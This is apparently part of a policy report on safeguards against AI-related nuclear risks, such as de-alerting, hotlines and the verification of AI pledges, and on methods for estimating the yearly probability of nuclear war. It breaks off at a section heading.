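The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) called for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. This would end the American president's sole authority, but it could delay a response if the second person was dead or out of reach. The rule would protect better against an impulsive leader than against a false warning, because two people who read the same mistaken briefing are likely to reach the same conclusion.

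### Gaining time

De-alerting changes weapons or procedures so that nobody can launch quickly, for example by storing warheads away from missiles. It could give leaders hours or days, while AI could save a few minutes of a missile's 30-minute flight. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly called on nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels and move away from launch on warning, and Kimball makes a similar proposal. One speaker at the 2026 workshop argued that slowness is useful in itself because diplomacy between people gives both sides a chance to show restraint.

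The cost is the option to launch silo missiles on warning, which Chambers and colleagues wanted to keep for the sake of deterrence.

De-alerting could also start a race to re-alert in a crisis. Suppose two states each need six hours to put their warheads back on their missiles. Each might begin early for fear that the other would finish first, and a state an hour behind would be vulnerable for that hour. Submarines at sea greatly reduce this danger because they could still retaliate. De-alerting silo missiles is therefore safest for states with secure submarines, and those states also have the least need for launch on warning.

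A rival can observe some forms of de-alerting, unlike most of the other safeguards. Inspectors could confirm that a missile had no warhead, and satellites might detect the vehicles bringing warheads back. There would be no such evidence if a state kept its missiles ready and only promised to wait for the first explosion before launching.

### Agreements between states

The 2025 workshop participants feared that states would assume the worst about each other, for example that a rival had connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that nuclear powers begin by agreeing on terms. According to Su and colleagues, even "NC3" refers mainly to software for command-and-control systems in China, whereas the American definition includes the wider infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. The two governments could therefore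 make the same promise about AI in NC3 but apply it to different systems.

Su and colleagues propose that each nuclear-armed state declare how it intends to use AI, perhaps with UN Security Council endorsement. These declarations would add the detail requested in resolution 80/23. Governments could lie or say very little, but rivals could compare a specific declaration with later intelligence.

The European Leadership Network recommends learning from the Vienna Document. This agreement from the end of the Cold War requires states in Europe and beyond to exchange military information, announce major activities in advance and consult when tension rises. A version for AI could start with voluntary notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, which other states could check against what they observed. The Vienna Document did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and a similar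 agreement on AI would mainly help states that wanted to avoid a misunderstanding.

Hotlines help governments clear up misunderstandings that have already begun. Moscow and Washington have had one since 1963, and in 2013 they agreed on another link for cyber incidents. Su and colleagues suggest new lines for AI-related operations, particularly between India and Pakistan, and the European Leadership Network wants governments to test all such lines regularly. Because both sides take part in a test, each can check that the line works.

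Even if the line works, the other side may not believe the message. A government whose drone had crossed a border would have reason to blame a malfunction whether or not there had been one. Fake videos circulated during the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025, and Shanahan warns that an adversary could fabricate statements by political or military leaders, so both sides need a way to prove who is speaking. Reporting a malfunction also reveals a weakness, so states might admit only to incidents that the other side had already noticed. They may be more open at home. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that domestic developers, laboratories and military operators report incidents to each other.

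The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for how their forces should behave when they met, covering incidents at sea in 1972 and dangerous military activities in 1989. Su and colleagues propose similar rules for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, possibly building on a voluntary naval code that China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. Such rules require no inspections because the crew on the other side can see a violation.

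Rules like these would be hardest to write for underwater encounters. A navy might want uncrewed vehicles to stay 50 kilometres away from its missile submarines, but it could not say where the submarines were without making them easier to attack. The states could instead agree on large areas that such vehicles would not enter. Those areas would still hint at where submarines patrol, and the other side's navy would give up a military advantage by not searching there.

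The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly also wants states to prevent cyber operations against NC3. A pledge to do so would reduce the fear that an opponent could disable the warning system or block a launch order, but each state would lose a source of intelligence and an option in war. The scope of the pledge would be hard to define. Su and colleagues report that American and Chinese experts who discussed the problem were concerned about spying on nuclear networks, attacks on systems that also serve other purposes, and third parties trying to provoke a conflict. Spying and sabotage can begin with the same kind of intrusion, so a state that discovers one may not know its purpose. If a state listed its protected networks, the list would also show its opponent what to target.

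The victim's own security staff might discover a violation, whereas foreign inspectors could not detect violations of most promises about AI. But the staff might not find the intrusion until years later, or might blame the wrong country.

### Why promises about AI are hard to verify

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification as a way to give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. Verification has to make it hard to lie without getting caught, but it does not have to make cheating impossible.

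Nuclear inspectors have usually had something physical to examine. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, but their warheads were arranged differently, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads emitted. Inspectors can also put seals on material and equipment to show whether anyone has tampered with them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

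If a state promised to keep AI out of its launch system, satellites could not verify the promise because they cannot observe software, and sending inspectors would not be enough on its own. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical traces separating permitted computations from prohibited ones. Similarly, a computer running hand-written rules can look identical to one running a trained model.

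If the inspectors could examine the software, they could record its digital fingerprint, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the program. But the state could install a different program after they left and restore the original before their next visit. The inspectors would have to monitor the computers continuously to rule this out.

No nuclear-armed state is likely to allow inspection of its warning or launch software. Access could show a rival how to blind the sensors or block the orders, so an inspection to check a promise could create the fear that the promise was meant to reduce. Even the European Leadership Network, which favours more openness, does not want confidence-building talks in Europe to seek disclosure of sensitive nuclear systems.

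Even full access to the software would leave some questions unanswered. Fujimoto and Benz argue that methods for working out what happens inside a neural network are not yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Examining the software also cannot show whether the officer who reads its output would be willing to reject it.

Some researchers hope to avoid these problems by monitoring computer chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Baker's argument that AI agreements could become about as verifiable as nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on hardware. They might count chips or rerun a computation to confirm that a state had described it truthfully. This approach suits limits on training the largest models, which takes enormous numbers of chips. It is much less useful for nuclear command, because a model that classifies radar signals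 could run on a few chips, and a state could train it in an ordinary data centre. Panda also notes that inspectors know roughly how much uranium or plutonium a bomb requires, but nobody can specify how much computing power makes an AI system dangerous.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require owners to switch off hardware that inspectors cannot otherwise check, and inspectors to confirm that it stays off. This would not work for a nuclear warning centre, which has to keep its computers running.

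Another approach is to make permitted and prohibited systems look different. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* attributes this idea to Hickey, who drew it from the same missile treaty. A state could build the last link in its launch system from electronics too simple to run a trained model, and let inspectors examine and seal it. This might prove that the component contained no AI, but not that the state had no second way to send a launch order or that AI had played no part in the decision.

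Governments may also fail to use the inspection rights they have. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the treaty banning chemical weapons allows members to demand an inspection at short notice, but none has ever done so. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal verification, and states have violated it.

### What a rival could check

The measures most likely to be verifiable are those that rivals can observe without inspecting software. Removing warheads changes hardware, both sides take part in hotline tests, and each side can see how the other's ships behave and whether an exercise matches its announcement. These measures make AI mistakes in a warning centre less dangerous by giving leaders time or a way to ask what is happening, but they do not limit what the AI does there.

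Several safeguards depend on each state's self-interest: independent warning channels, testing, training, better interfaces and keeping AI out of the launch decision. That motive can be strong, because a state that prevents its own false alarms benefits even if its rivals do nothing. It is weaker when a safeguard slows the state down and the state fears losing its weapons in an attack. The state may then see testing as an unacceptable delay, and its rivals would not know if it stopped testing.

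| Measure | Failure addressed | How another state could check it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI ordering a launch | A machine starts a nuclear war | Hardly at all, though inspectors could check drones for warheads | Political promises by some states, no treaty |
| Air gap around launch systems | An AI agent or attacker reaches the launch network | Only by inspecting secret sites | Proposed; actual arrangements mostly secret |
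| Review of each new use of AI | A support tool spreads into sensitive decisions | Not possible from outside | Proposed |
| Warning channel without AI | A model reports a false attack or misses a real one | Partly: sensors may be visible, but not how staff use them | The United States uses two kinds of sensor, not necessarily free of AI |
| Testing before adoption | A military relies on a faulty model | Published summaries, taken on trust | Proposed in detail for the United States |
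| Fail-safe reviews | Old safeguards do not cover new threats | Published summaries, taken on trust | Two known American reviews |
| Training, disclosure and interfaces | People accept a machine's error | Not possible from outside | Some military training in AI, no shared nuclear standard |
| Two people for every decision | One leader acts rashly | The law may be public, but not what happens in a crisis | Proposed; the US president still decides alone |
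| De-alerting | Leaders have too little time | Inspectors and satellites, if the state removes warheads | Proposed; the United States can still launch on warning |
| Exchange of definitions and doctrine | States assume the worst about each other | Comparison with intelligence and observed exercises | Proposed for AI, with the Vienna Document as a model |
| Hotlines and incident notices | One side mistakes an accident for an attack | Joint tests | Some lines exist; the United States and China announced an AI channel in September |
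| Rules for military encounters | An autonomous vehicle provokes a clash | Direct observation, except underwater | Rules exist for ships and aircraft, proposed for AI |
| Pledge not to attack NC3 by cyber means | A state fears losing control of its weapons | The victim may discover an intrusion | Proposed |

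## How the probability of nuclear war has been estimated

The value of these safeguards depends partly on how likely nuclear war is. Governments already act on estimates of this risk. In autumn 2022, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence estimated a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled his troops in Kherson. This fear apparently led Washington to warn Moscow about the consequences, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), which cites Woodward.

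The 50% applied only if the encirclement happened, so quoting it without that condition overstates the danger. For example, if the encirclement had a hypothetical 10% chance of happening, the chance of nuclear use by this route was 5%, a tenth of the quoted figure.

### What a figure must specify

An estimate has to specify which states it covers, what counts as nuclear war, what period it applies to, and what conditions it assumes. The period matters because a war is much less likely next Wednesday afternoon than at some time in the next decade (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018, *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*).

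Researchers also define nuclear war differently. Baum and his colleagues define it as a nuclear attack by one state on another, which excludes a terrorist bomb or an accidental explosion unless it leads to such an attack. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, count only incidents with nuclear weapons that kill more than 10 million people within five years. A nuclear strike on a fleet at sea would be a nuclear war by the first definition but not by the second. The Carnegie Endowment's study counted even a nuclear test as nuclear use if a state conducted it outside its own territory.

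### How a yearly risk accumulates

If the chance of war in any one year is p, the chance of getting through that year without a war is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one war is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman estimates the risk of a major nuclear war at around 1% a year. He applies this to a child born today who lives for 85 years, whose chance of experiencing a nuclear war would be 1 − 0.99^85, or about 57%. (Adding up the yearly chances would give 85%, but that counts a future with two wars twice.) At a third of a percent a year, the lifetime chance is about 25%, and at 3% it is about 92%.

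The same formula can turn a long-term forecast into a yearly one. A 5% chance of war between mid-2024 and the start of 2045 corresponds to about 0.25% a year.

The risk changes from year to year, but these calculations treat it as constant. Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He uses a constant rate because nobody can predict when the next dangerous month will come.

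Uncertainty about p also matters, because a long-term estimate can be wrong even if the average yearly risk is right. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, which averages 1%. The chance of war over 85 years is about 8% in the first case and 80% in the second. The average of those is 44%, compared with 57% if the yearly risk were known to be 1%.

### The historical record

The simplest method is to count past nuclear wars. There has been one, in 1945, and it is a poor guide to the present. As the Carnegie Endowment points out, Japan did not know that nuclear weapons existed, so the United States could not force a surrender by threatening to use them. Japan also could not retaliate in kind. The 81 years since then without a nuclear attack are more useful evidence. The table shows how likely such a period would be at different levels of risk.

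| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without a nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 practically rules out an annual risk of 10% and makes 3% doubtful, but it is much less useful for distinguishing between smaller risks. Such a long period without nuclear war is only about twice as likely at an annual risk of 0.1% as at 1%, and almost equally likely at 0.1% and 0.01%.

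The record of years without nuclear war sets an upper limit on the risk, just as a warning system's record does for its false-alarm rate. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tested their model against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012. They could reject, with 95% confidence, an estimate above 8% a year. The same test on 81 years gives a limit of about 3.6%.

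A single estimate, unlike a limit, requires an assumption about how likely each level of risk was before looking at the record. A common choice is to treat every yearly risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 81 years without a war, this gives an average of 1 in 83, or 1.2% a year. But few people would have thought a yearly risk between 90% and 91% as plausible as one below 1%. Someone who started with a lower expectation would end with a lower estimate, and 81 years of data is too little to make the two estimates agree.

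### Near misses and chains of events

Hellman tries to learn more from the historical record by examining how close the world came to nuclear war in the years when none occurred. He uses probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear power and spaceflight that multiplies the probabilities of the steps along each route to a disaster, then adds the results for the different routes.

His example is the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal crash until July 2000. That month, a tyre burst on a piece of debris, the fragments ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. The first two steps had happened many times before. Concorde tyres had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank. Engineers could have estimated the chance of the last two steps from fires on other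 aircraft.

The probabilities of the individual steps towards nuclear war are hard to estimate. During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers forced a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain ordered his men to arm it, and another officer persuaded him not to go ahead. Hellman suggests a chance of about 25% that the submarine would have fired, partly because one of the two officers wanted to fire. But two officers are a tiny sample, and Baum and colleagues cite other accounts in which the submarine was never close to firing.

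Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, also disagreed about the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to war, although they had attended the same meetings. Kennedy reportedly put it between one in three and even, whereas Bundy put it at one in 100. Kennedy's upper figure is 50 times Bundy's. There was one such crisis in the 66 years that Hellman considers, so Kennedy's figures imply a risk of about 0.5% to 0.8% a year from crises of this kind, and Bundy's implies 0.015%.

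Hellman reaches his own estimate by setting an upper and a lower limit. He considers 10% a year too high because the world has survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence. He considers 0.1% a year too low because, at that rate, current policies could probably continue for about a thousand years. That would be long enough for about 15 crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis, and he expects at least one of them would lead to nuclear war. He concludes that the risk is on the order of 1% a year, meaning anywhere from a third of a percent to 3%.

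The upper limit is well supported, but the lower one depends on how dangerous each crisis is. If each crisis has a one in three chance of leading to war, at least one of 15 crises would almost certainly do so. On Bundy's figure, the chance would be only 14%, and a risk below 0.1% a year would be quite possible. Choosing a value midway between the limits is also a convention, since the limits alone don't justify preferring the middle.

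Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including the Cuban missile crisis and false alarms. If each had a 10% chance of causing one, the world would have had only about a 0.2% chance of avoiding nuclear war. At 1% each, the chance would have been 55%. The incidents therefore can't all have been very close to war, but some may have been. Historians disagree about which, if any, were. Patricia Lewis and colleagues argued in 2014 that many incidents came quite close, while Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since 1945 had.

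Baum and colleagues set out 14 connected scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin, which may cover every possibility. In some, a state knowingly strikes first. In others, a state strikes first in the mistaken belief that it is retaliating. Adding up the probabilities of the scenarios would in principle give the total risk, but Baum and colleagues decline to do so because they expect that any total would need a lot of guesswork and would probably be badly wrong.

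### A small event tree

An invented example shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. An event tree starts with something that could lead to disaster and follows what might happen next. Suppose there is one serious false alarm a year, a 1% chance that leaders believe it, and a 1% chance that they launch if they do:

1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year

If each of the two guessed chances could be ten times higher or lower, the risk could be anywhere from 1 in 100 a year (1 × 0.1 × 0.1) to 1 in 1,000,000. Over 85 years, the chance of war would be 57% at the high end and about 1 in 12,000 at the low end. These extremes occur only if both guesses are wrong in the same direction, but an error in one alone could still put the annual risk anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

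Leaving out a route to nuclear war can distort an estimate as much as guessing a number badly. If nuclear powers also fought a conventional war once a century, and each such war had a 5% chance of turning nuclear, the annual risk would rise by 5 in 10,000, to six times the risk from false alarms alone.

AI could change any of these inputs. For example, if better software halved the number of serious alarms but made leaders twice as likely to believe the remaining ones, the risk from false alarms would still be 1 in 10,000.

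### A model of war by false alarm

Barrett and his co-authors built a much larger model of this kind for the United States and Russia. They used a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works backwards to the events that could cause it. In their model, a false alarm leads to war only if officers consider it serious enough to involve the country's leaders and those leaders decide to launch. The model treats calm periods and crises separately. In a crisis, a minor alarm can also become dangerous if nobody explains it before time runs out.

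They used ranges for most of the inputs. For example, they put the chance of a US–Russian crisis between 0% and 6% a year, most likely 2%, based on one such crisis, the Cuban missile crisis, in 50 years. A computer then drew 10,000 combinations of inputs and calculated the risk for each. The table gives the results from their preprint.

| Assumption | Mean yearly risk | Median yearly risk | Range containing 90% of results |
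|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch on a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might do so only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The means are higher than the medians because a few combinations produced very high risks. Estimates quoted from the same model can therefore differ by a factor of two or three, depending on whether they use the mean or the median.

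The weakest input is the chance that leaders would launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a president to consider an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995, and analysts dispute how dangerous it was. For an event that has never happened, their method starts by treating every probability as equally likely, then adjusts for the cases in which the event could have happened. After a single case without a launch, this gives an average chance of one in three that the next case would end in a launch. They acknowledge that this is perhaps the clearest shortcoming of their approach.

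The method also understates the benefit of reducing false alarms, including any reduction achieved by using AI in warning systems. When there have been fewer false alarms, there is less evidence that officers handle them safely, so the model raises its estimate of the chance that the next one will reach the leaders. Halving the number of false alarms therefore cuts the estimated risk by less than half.

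Barrett and colleagues also used the model to compare safeguards. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk under the first assumption would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, because leaders would have more time to decide. If both lowered their alert level half the time, the median would fall to 0.5%. The second result follows almost directly from the assumption that no false alarm could cause a launch while forces were at the lower level.

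Their median is close to Hellman's 1%, but this is weak confirmation because they took their crisis rate from his earlier work. The two figures also differ in scope, since Hellman's includes every route to a major nuclear war and theirs covers only launches caused by a mistaken belief that the other side has attacked.

### Surveys of experts

Another approach is to ask specialists for their estimates. Williams and colleagues summarise several earlier surveys. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median chance of 29% that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within 50 years, and 23 non-experts gave a median of 30%. In 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 specialists in national security and the spread of nuclear weapons. Their median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack was 10% within five years and 20% within ten.

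No nuclear attack took place in those ten years. An event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five, so this doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. Lugar's survey design is a better reason for doubt. Barrett and colleagues think it probably pushed the answers up, partly by drawing people towards the numbers on the form. Most respondents also expected an attack by terrorists rather than a government, so the survey is not a forecast of nuclear war between states.

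In 2024, Williams and colleagues from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network ran the largest survey so far. They asked 110 nuclear experts, 41 "superforecasters" (people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public to estimate the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045.

| Group | Median chance of more than 10 million deaths by 2045 | Middle half of answers |
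|---|---|---|
| 110 experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| 401 members of the public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts and superforecasters spent a median of nine hours on two questionnaires and explained their answers in writing. Those with higher estimates pointed to new military technology, the weakening of arms control and conflicts between nuclear powers. Those with lower estimates stressed that deterrence had worked since 1945 and that killing 10 million people would probably require attacks on major cities.

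Participants also said how particular events would change their forecasts. The median expert gave a 5% chance of a conflict between Russia and the United States causing more than 500 deaths by 2030, and would roughly triple the forecast of catastrophe if one occurred. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would roughly double the forecast. An event can raise a forecast by revealing that relations are worse than people thought, so these answers do not measure cause and effect.

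Even careful participants found it hard to keep their probabilities consistent. Some put the risk below their overall estimate both if an event happened and if it did not, which is impossible. The researchers discarded fewer than 5% of the forecasts for such reasons, but a third of the participants had made at least one of the discarded forecasts.

The result also depends heavily on who answers. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia or Eastern Europe. Superforecasters have a proven record, but mostly on questions with answers one to six months away, so that record does not establish which group is more accurate about 2045.

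Because nobody can score these forecasts for decades, Williams and colleagues also asked participants to predict the experts' median answer. The third of the experts who predicted it least accurately had a median forecast of catastrophe of 25%, compared with 0.5% for the middle third and 2% for the most accurate third. The high estimates could still be correct, because people often assume that others share their opinions, so someone with an unusual view would tend to guess the group's view badly.

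Williams and colleagues cite surveys in which the proportion of American adults who thought a nuclear war within ten years was fairly or very likely rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% in February 2024. The 67% is the share of adults who held this view, not the probability that the public assigned to war.

### Tournaments, platforms and step-by-step forecasts

Unlike most surveys, forecasting tournaments let participants compare and revise their answers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other before giving final estimates. The median expert on nuclear or other catastrophic risks gave a 3.4% chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least 10% by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave about 1.8%. The discussions did not close the gap between the groups.

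Online platforms such as Metaculus do something similar continuously. Users enter probabilities for questions with fixed wording and a deadline, and the site combines them into a running forecast. This figure can change within hours of news, so it is meaningful only with its date and the exact question. The sites also score users on questions whose deadlines have passed, but these scores are little help in judging forecasts of nuclear war, because someone who had always given it a 0% chance would have a perfect score so far. Prediction markets, where people bet money, have a further problem, because a trader who correctly predicted a large nuclear war might be unable to collect the winnings.

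Good forecasters can also disagree widely. The Carnegie Endowment reports that in March 2022, eight people with excellent forecasting records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. The highest estimate was 0.02%, about four million times the lowest.

The Carnegie Endowment investigated such disagreements in three workshops in 2024, with 36 experts and forecasters. In each workshop, participants considered four imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and either North Korea, Russia or China, all starting with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance that a crisis would escalate through five further stages: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state. They could also give a probability for skipping stages.

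For one of the Chinese crises, the highest estimate of the probability of an attack on a US state was about a hundred billion billion times the lowest (20 orders of magnitude). Much of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each a 1% chance gets 1 in 10 billion, so a tenfold difference at each step becomes a 100,000-fold difference in the result. The Carnegie Endowment cautions that the smallest estimates probably all mean that the participant considered such an attack practically impossible.

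Participants were also surprisingly sure of how a war would unfold. If a crisis ended in an attack on a US state, they thought there was, on average, a 70% to 75% chance that it would follow the route they considered most likely, out of 16. But they disagreed about which route that was, choosing between five and eight different ones for each crisis, so most of them must have been overconfident or wrong. Expertise made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was.

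### Which estimates can be compared

The table converts the published figures into yearly ones where possible. The last column shows which figures describe similar events, though the definitions differ even within a group.

| Estimate | Method | Event and period | Published result | Rough yearly risk | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Near misses and limits | Major nuclear war, per year | About 1% | 0.33% to 3% | US–Russian war |
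| Barrett and colleagues | Fault tree | US or Russian launch after a false alarm, per year | Medians of 0.3% and 0.9% | 0.3% to 0.9% | US–Russian war |
| 1997 survey | 11 experts | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% | Any nuclear attack |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | 79 experts | Any attack, including by terrorists, within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% | Any nuclear attack |
| 2022 tournament | Experts; superforecasters | At least 10% of humanity killed by 2050 | 3.4%; 1.8% | 0.12%; 0.06% | Mass deaths |
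| Williams and colleagues | Experts; superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5%; 1% | 0.25%; 0.05% | Mass deaths |
| Carnegie Endowment | Step-by-step forecasts | Nuclear war after a given crisis | Up to 20 orders of magnitude apart | None, because it assumes a crisis | None |
| Baum and colleagues | 14 scenarios | Nuclear attack by one state on another | No total given | None | None |

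Some estimates within the same group contradict each other. A launch after a false alarm is only one route to a US–Russian war, yet Barrett and colleagues' mean of 2% is twice Hellman's estimate for all routes. Similarly, the superforecasters' yearly figures make a war that kills a tenth of humanity slightly more likely than one that kills more than 10 million people, which is impossible because any war of the first kind is also one of the second. The two groups of superforecasters answered two years apart, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the gap of 0.01 percentage points is clearly too small to be meaningful.

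The yearly figures range from 0.05% to 3%, a factor of 60. Some of this spread arises because the estimates cover different events, from a single terrorist bomb to an event that kills 10 million people. But the experts and superforecasters in the 2024 survey answered the same question, and their medians still differed by a factor of five.

### Estimates of AI's effect

None of these studies estimates how much AI raises or lowers the total risk. The closest is the 2024 survey, in which Williams and colleagues asked participants to imagine that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had jointly developed a way to assess the risks of AI in NC3 and agreed to a moratorium on high-risk AI models there. The median expert thought this would reduce the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought it would do so by 7%. About a fifth of the experts expected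 no effect, and nobody in either group expected the policy to increase the risk.

The policy combined two measures, so the 20% figure does not isolate the risk caused by AI. Better relations between the five states while they worked on a common method might help regardless of AI's effect. The policy also left out AI outside nuclear command, such as software for choosing conventional targets, and AI in the other four nuclear-armed states. It did not address how AI might reduce the danger, for example by exposing false alarms.

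The survey also asked about missile submarines becoming easier to find, which some fear AI will cause. The median participant would not change their forecast of catastrophe if this happened, whatever the cause. Some expected more risk and others less, which may reflect the same disagreement about whether a frightened state would strike first or hold back.

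## Why no reliable probability of nuclear war follows

A reliable probability of nuclear war would have to be well calibrated and stable. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. An estimate is stable if it hardly changes when someone replaces one reasonable assumption with another. The published estimates range from about 0.05% to 3% a year, partly because they cover different events. Nobody can check how well calibrated they are, and they change a lot with the method or the forecasters. Better forecasting could narrow some of the gaps, but the main obstacle is that there have been too few nuclear wars to learn from.

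### What 77 years without a nuclear war can show

The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in August 1949, so 1950 was the first full year in which two rival states had them. Including 2026, there have been 77 such years without a nuclear war. Suppose that the yearly risk, p, was the same throughout, and that what happened in one year did not affect the next. One way to limit p is to find the value at which 77 years without war would be a one-in-twenty piece of luck:

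(1 − p)^77 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.8%

This is the 95% upper limit. The record sets no matching lower limit.

A single estimate also depends on the starting assumption about how likely each level of risk is, which statisticians call a prior. The uniform prior, which treats every yearly risk as equally likely, gives an average yearly risk of 1 in 79, or about 1.3%. Statisticians also commonly use the Jeffreys prior because it leads to the same conclusions whether they express the risk as a probability or as odds. It puts more weight on risks near 0% and 100%, and gives an average of 1 in 156, or about 0.6%.

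The third prior in the table gives equal weight to every tenfold range of risk, so a risk between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 is as likely as one between 10% and 100%.

| Prior | Average yearly risk after 77 years without war | Chance of another 77 years without war |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.3% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 71% |
| Equal weight to each tenfold range, from 1 in 1,000,000 upwards | 0.14% | 92% |

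The highest average is about nine times the lowest, although all three use the same data, because with no nuclear wars on record the estimate depends largely on the choice of prior. If there had been seven nuclear wars in those 77 years, the averages would be 10.1%, 9.6% and 9.0%, and the choice would hardly matter.

The uniform prior is pessimistic, though it looks like a neutral choice. Someone who held it in 1950 would have given the world only a 1 in 78 chance of reaching the end of 2026 without a nuclear war. Few people can have been that pessimistic, and the data can't show how pessimistic they should have been.

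### Why past years may be a poor guide

The calculation also assumed a constant risk, which is certainly wrong. Suppose that the risk was 2% a year from 1950 to 1989 and has been 0.1% since. The chance of 77 years without war would then be 43%, the same as if the risk had been 1.1% every year. The record fits both histories equally well, but the present risk is about ten times higher in the second.

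The risk could also have risen. Leaders and arsenals change, the last treaty limiting American and Russian weapons has expired, and AI is entering command systems. If these changes made only the last five years relevant, the 95% upper limit would be 45% a year.

Analysts cannot simply adjust the old rate for what has changed, because they disagree about whether some changes raise or lower the risk. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (National Academies, 2023) gives the examples of buying more nuclear weapons and building missile defences. Congress ordered that study, and *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021) traces the idea for it to a 2008 proposal by Martin Hellman.

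The years are not independent either. A crisis can last from one year into the next, and it increases several dangers at once because forces go on alert, patrols run into each other more often, and officers more readily believe a false alarm. If nearly all the danger came from crises as serious as the Cuban missile crisis, and there had been three of them, the record would amount to three trials instead of 77. The upper limit on the chance that such a crisis leads to war would then be 63%.

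Breaking the risk into scenarios does not avoid the problem, because the scenarios overlap and some are missing. The National Academies list seven classes of scenario: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic (in which a third party draws others into war), accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. An accident can also misinform the other side, so treating the classes as separate gives the wrong total. The committee warns that its list is incomplete, that omitted scenarios lead to underestimates, and that a future nuclear war might well begin in a way that current analyses have overlooked. In March 2022, for example, a malfunction during maintenance sent an Indian missile into Pakistan, a scenario that earlier estimates would have left out if analysts had not thought of it.

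### Near misses and histories nobody can see

Governments keep some near misses secret, but it is not obvious how this biases an estimate. Suppose historians know of 10 serious incidents since 1950, and newly opened archives reveal 90 more. Incidents would seem more common, but each would seem less dangerous, because all 100 passed without war. With a uniform prior for the chance that an incident leads to war, the estimated yearly risk would rise only from 1.1% to 1.3%.

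The details of those incidents would matter more than their number. Files showing that a crew had tried to launch a missile and that only a fault had stopped it would justify a much higher estimate, while files showing that officers had dismissed every alarm within a minute would justify a lower one. Without the files, an analyst has to guess which kind of incident is more common.

The survivors of a dangerous period also see a biased sample of what could have happened. If 1,000 planets each had a 1% yearly risk of a war that kills everyone, and another 1,000 had a 3% risk, about 460 planets in the first group and 96 in the second would still be inhabited after 77 years. Historians on every inhabited planet in both groups would find that no such war had happened there.

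Philosophers disagree about what these historians could infer. Some say the historians' record is worthless as evidence about this kind of war, because nobody could be alive to find a different one. Others say it still counts, because 83% of the surviving planets are in the safer group. This dispute applies only to wars that would leave nobody to study them. If a nuclear exchange had destroyed ten cities in 1983, billions of people would remember it, so the absence of such an exchange is ordinary evidence.

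### Forecasts that change the outcome or cannot be scored

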